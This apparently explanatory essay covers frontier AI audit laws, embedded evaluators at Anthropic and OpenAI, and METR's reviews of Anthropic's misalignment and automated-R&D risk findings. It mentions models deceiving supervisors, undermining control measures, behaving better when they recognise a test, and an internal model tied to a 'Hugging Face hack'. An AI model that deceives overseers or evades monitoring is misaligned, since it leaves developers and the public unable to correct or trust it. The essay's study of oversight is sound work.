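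The researchers could also train their probes on cases where they knew the correct answer, but an auditor who suspects that a frontier model has learned to deceive its developer has no confirmed lies to train probes on. The experiments did not test how much an auditor learns from interviews, logs and minutes, which will probably provide most of the evidence in Illinois.

### Audits in federal law

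Congress could require audits nationally. Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, as one proposal for auditing frontier companies. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of another, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this draft would make each large developer hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year.

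The Obernolte–Trahan draft would go further than SB 315, because the auditor would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. The developer in the earlier example would have to defend its 60% limit as well as show that it had kept to it. The draft also calls for "ongoing verification", which could mean having an auditor permanently inside the company, as some developers have begun to allow voluntarily.

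In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block the release of any that failed safety tests. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the company's accompanying plan, independent evaluators would publish their own view of the risks and comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The company also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and pooled funding to keep them financially independent, which would address the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

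Congress could also override state laws on frontier safety, which might end Illinois's audits before the first one begins. The best argument for an override is that developers should not have to undergo a slightly different audit in every state, but the states have already tried to limit duplication. SB 315 lets a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead, if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar rules where practicable. A federal law as strong as SB 315 could therefore replace most of the Illinois law's requirements without overriding it. Developers would gain more from an override if the federal law were weaker.

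The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also give broad power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body that the Commerce Department set up under that name in 2025. The Center would evaluate AI systems itself, license and discipline the auditors, and review their findings. Because the president can fire the commerce secretary, an administration could press the Center to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Encode, an AI safety group, raised a similar concern about California's proposed commission and asked that the legislature appoint some of its members, so that no one branch of government had undue influence.

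Brundage and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. The government would have final approval of the standards. An administration could still obstruct the body by refusing approval, but it would have less control over individual audits than if its own officials licensed the auditors.

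## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois's safety audits do not have to begin before 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside evaluators work inside the companies in the autumn of 2026, without any law requiring it. These evaluators can study material that no published safety plan contains, such as a model's training records. The companies keep considerable control over how much of it becomes public.

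### Two offers and a list of conditions

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks and said that Anthropic would begin without waiting for its rivals. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

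On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with conditions in a public letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum demanded that evaluators have the same access to systems, data and tools as a company's own assessors, be able to go to its board, and be free to publish their results without fear of retaliation. The forum also demanded that each company admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

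Freedom to publish was the hardest point to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both still wanted strict control on 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

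Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that new evaluators needed its approval for their reports until they understood its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it typically cuts only confidential material and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts were large. These replies don't really contradict the Reuters story, because a company without a veto can still shape a report through redactions.

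The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second idea would protect secrets but make the evaluations somewhat worse, since someone who has seen only one company cannot easily tell whether its precautions are unusually weak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered the risks from AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in a single exercise.

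### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff can use almost the same tools and systems as the company's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, the company can require certain redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

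OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one, plus selected safety tests and records of past training and testing |
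| Choice of questions | METR decides its own methods and findings, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's own alignment tests; Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions; METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depend on them | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information; Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |
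| Veto or delay | No veto | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay |
| Payment | None; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | None; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| Ending | Amodei promised "ongoing" access, but no law stops Anthropic from withdrawing it | Ends after six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

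Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI may be retreating, because it described the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The pilot could still lead to something better, and OpenAI has agreed in outline to give Transluce broader access next year.

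The restriction on what Transluce may publish matters more than the short timetable. Its staff may test at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it, so Transluce's public findings will cover only models already on the market. If the staff find that an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face hack deceives its supervisors, Transluce can tell OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

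Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Apollo accepted an unusual rule about interviews. According to Mowshowitz, it may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test before a deadline, but OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no record of it exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block employees' testimony that Apollo cannot establish independently.

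METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI picked the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does much less to hold OpenAI to account.

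Anthropic's arrangements also vary. It gives SecureBio and Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish than it gives METR. Readers therefore need to see the contract to know how much access an "embedded evaluator" has and what it may publish.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from models it had by 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release, so the public could not test it.

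Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally. Others concern safeguards, such as automated monitoring of how staff use the models, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered.

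METR's assessment came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Since developers are trying to make their models more capable, a "low" rating on these grounds gives no reason to expect the same rating for the next model.

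The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had agreed to the review before the October arrangement and relied solely on the internal version of the report. They therefore had to trust Anthropic's evidence and could judge only whether it supported the conclusion.

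The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could learn from METR's review that they should be less optimistic about the monitoring, but not how much less.

Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is some evidence of good faith, although Anthropic might treat a finding of high risk differently.

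### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's next two reports, published on 5 November, covered automated research, in which AI helps build its successors and may speed up progress so much that safeguards can't keep up. METR had much deeper access this time, including extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

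The public could not see most of the evidence for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The October review had been published without redactions. METR had better access this time and could report more, which also meant there was more for Anthropic to redact.

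*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers miss. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

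How much a reader should learn from a verdict of "low risk" depends on how often the assessment would give the same verdict about a dangerous model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment returns "low" for 95% of safe models. If it also returns "low" for 60% of dangerous ones, the chance that the risk is high after a "low" verdict is:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

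If the assessment missed only 10% of dangerous models, the chance would drop to about 3%. Nobody has real figures like these for frontier models. But evaluators can publish their doubts about a method even when they cannot publish its results, as METR did in October, and those doubts deserve as much attention as the headline conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to verify. Publishing the evidence lets others reach their own view and exposes evaluators who were careless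 or too friendly to the companies.

The November redactions hid the kind of evidence to which Cotra's argument applies most strongly. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A second opinion on such evidence would be very valuable.

### Attackers and rivals

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because details of a company's monitoring could help an attacker. Anthropic gives this as one reason for letting evaluators see what it cannot publish. Its other reason is that some information is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company has and how it trains its models.

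Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety argument, since faster rivals might leave everyone less time to make the technology safe. A company that only wanted to stay ahead would also say this. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more, and Anthropic itself may not clearly separate the two.

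The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator needs to know about the speed-up in Anthropic's research to estimate how soon models might outgrow the company's safeguards, but a competitor could use the details behind the speed-up to replicate it.

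Cotra partly counters the commercial argument for secrecy by saying that researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' safety reports to learn how to monitor and train models, and find too little detail in them. Competitors could share the details privately instead, but Cotra says people have tried this and found it very difficult. If so, keeping safety methods from rivals makes the whole industry less safe. The fear of helping rivals is a much better reason to hide techniques that make models more capable than to hide techniques that make them easier to control, though some techniques do both.

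Companies with the power to redact sometimes disclose embarrassing information anyway. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's public report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors.

### Who should decide what to remove

The easiest improvement is to make companies justify each redaction. Apollo's agreement already bars OpenAI from requesting one merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Companies could also state whether each redacted passage would help attackers or competitors, and when it will be safe to release. For instance, a flaw in a monitoring system needs to stay secret only until the company has fixed it. If an exact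 figure is sensitive, the report might give a range instead.

Stated reasons are of limited use if only the company judges them. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. It is a check on the managers, but it belongs to the organisation whose secrets are at stake. A neutral arbiter would read the disputed passage in private, as a judge reads a trade secret, and decide whether the harm from publishing it outweighed the public's interest.

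It is unclear who would appoint the arbiter. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body before Amodei's essay. Such a body could find people with the right expertise, but if the companies controlled it, they would again be judging their own redactions. A court or public agency would be more independent but probably slower, and a ruling is of little use once a newer model has replaced the one in question.

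A third option is to send the full report to a regulator and a redacted one to the public. Officials could then compare the two and act on what they found. This would also settle what happens when Transluce finds something alarming in an internal-only model. But developers would have less reason to invite evaluators in if they expected every candid finding to reach a government that might sue them, so this option would probably work only if the law required them to admit evaluators.

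### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. The comparison with banks fails on this last point, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority and a bank that dislikes the supervisor's findings cannot dismiss the supervisor. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, makes a milder criticism in Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. He thinks the companies' openness is good but insufficient, since it depends "only" on their goodwill.

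The charge of closeness has some basis. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

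Other critics object to the evaluators' outlook and, according to Curi, have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made reducing catastrophic risk from AI one of its main causes. Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

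METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. People in the field point out that the field has always been small, and that former employees of the companies are often the best qualified to examine them.

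These are fair answers about money and expertise, but they don't settle the question of outlook. The two accusations also imply different biases. Friendship with a company's staff would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while a conviction that AI may cause a catastrophe would tend to make it severe, at least about that danger. That conviction might also lead it to neglect more ordinary harms, such as discrimination. METR's reviews this autumn do not look lenient, since they criticised Anthropic's evidence and suggested that the company might have passed its own warning threshold. They are weaker evidence of how METR would behave if its access were at risk, because both times it agreed with the company under review on the central question.

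Evaluators who stayed outside the company would keep their independence but lack most of the information they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. By then a company may have used it internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by sending a model questions. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the Hugging Face incident supports the conclusion, since the trouble began well before any final test.

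Using more kinds of evaluators would reduce the influence of any one social circle. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and have fewer ties to the safety movement, but they have their own commercial interests. Anthropic pays Faculty for its evaluation and, according to a Next Web headline that Stan links to, acknowledged when it announced the deal that such work should not be funded this way. If two evaluators with different backgrounds and separate funding read the same unredacted evidence and agreed, the public would have more reason to believe them than to believe either one alone.
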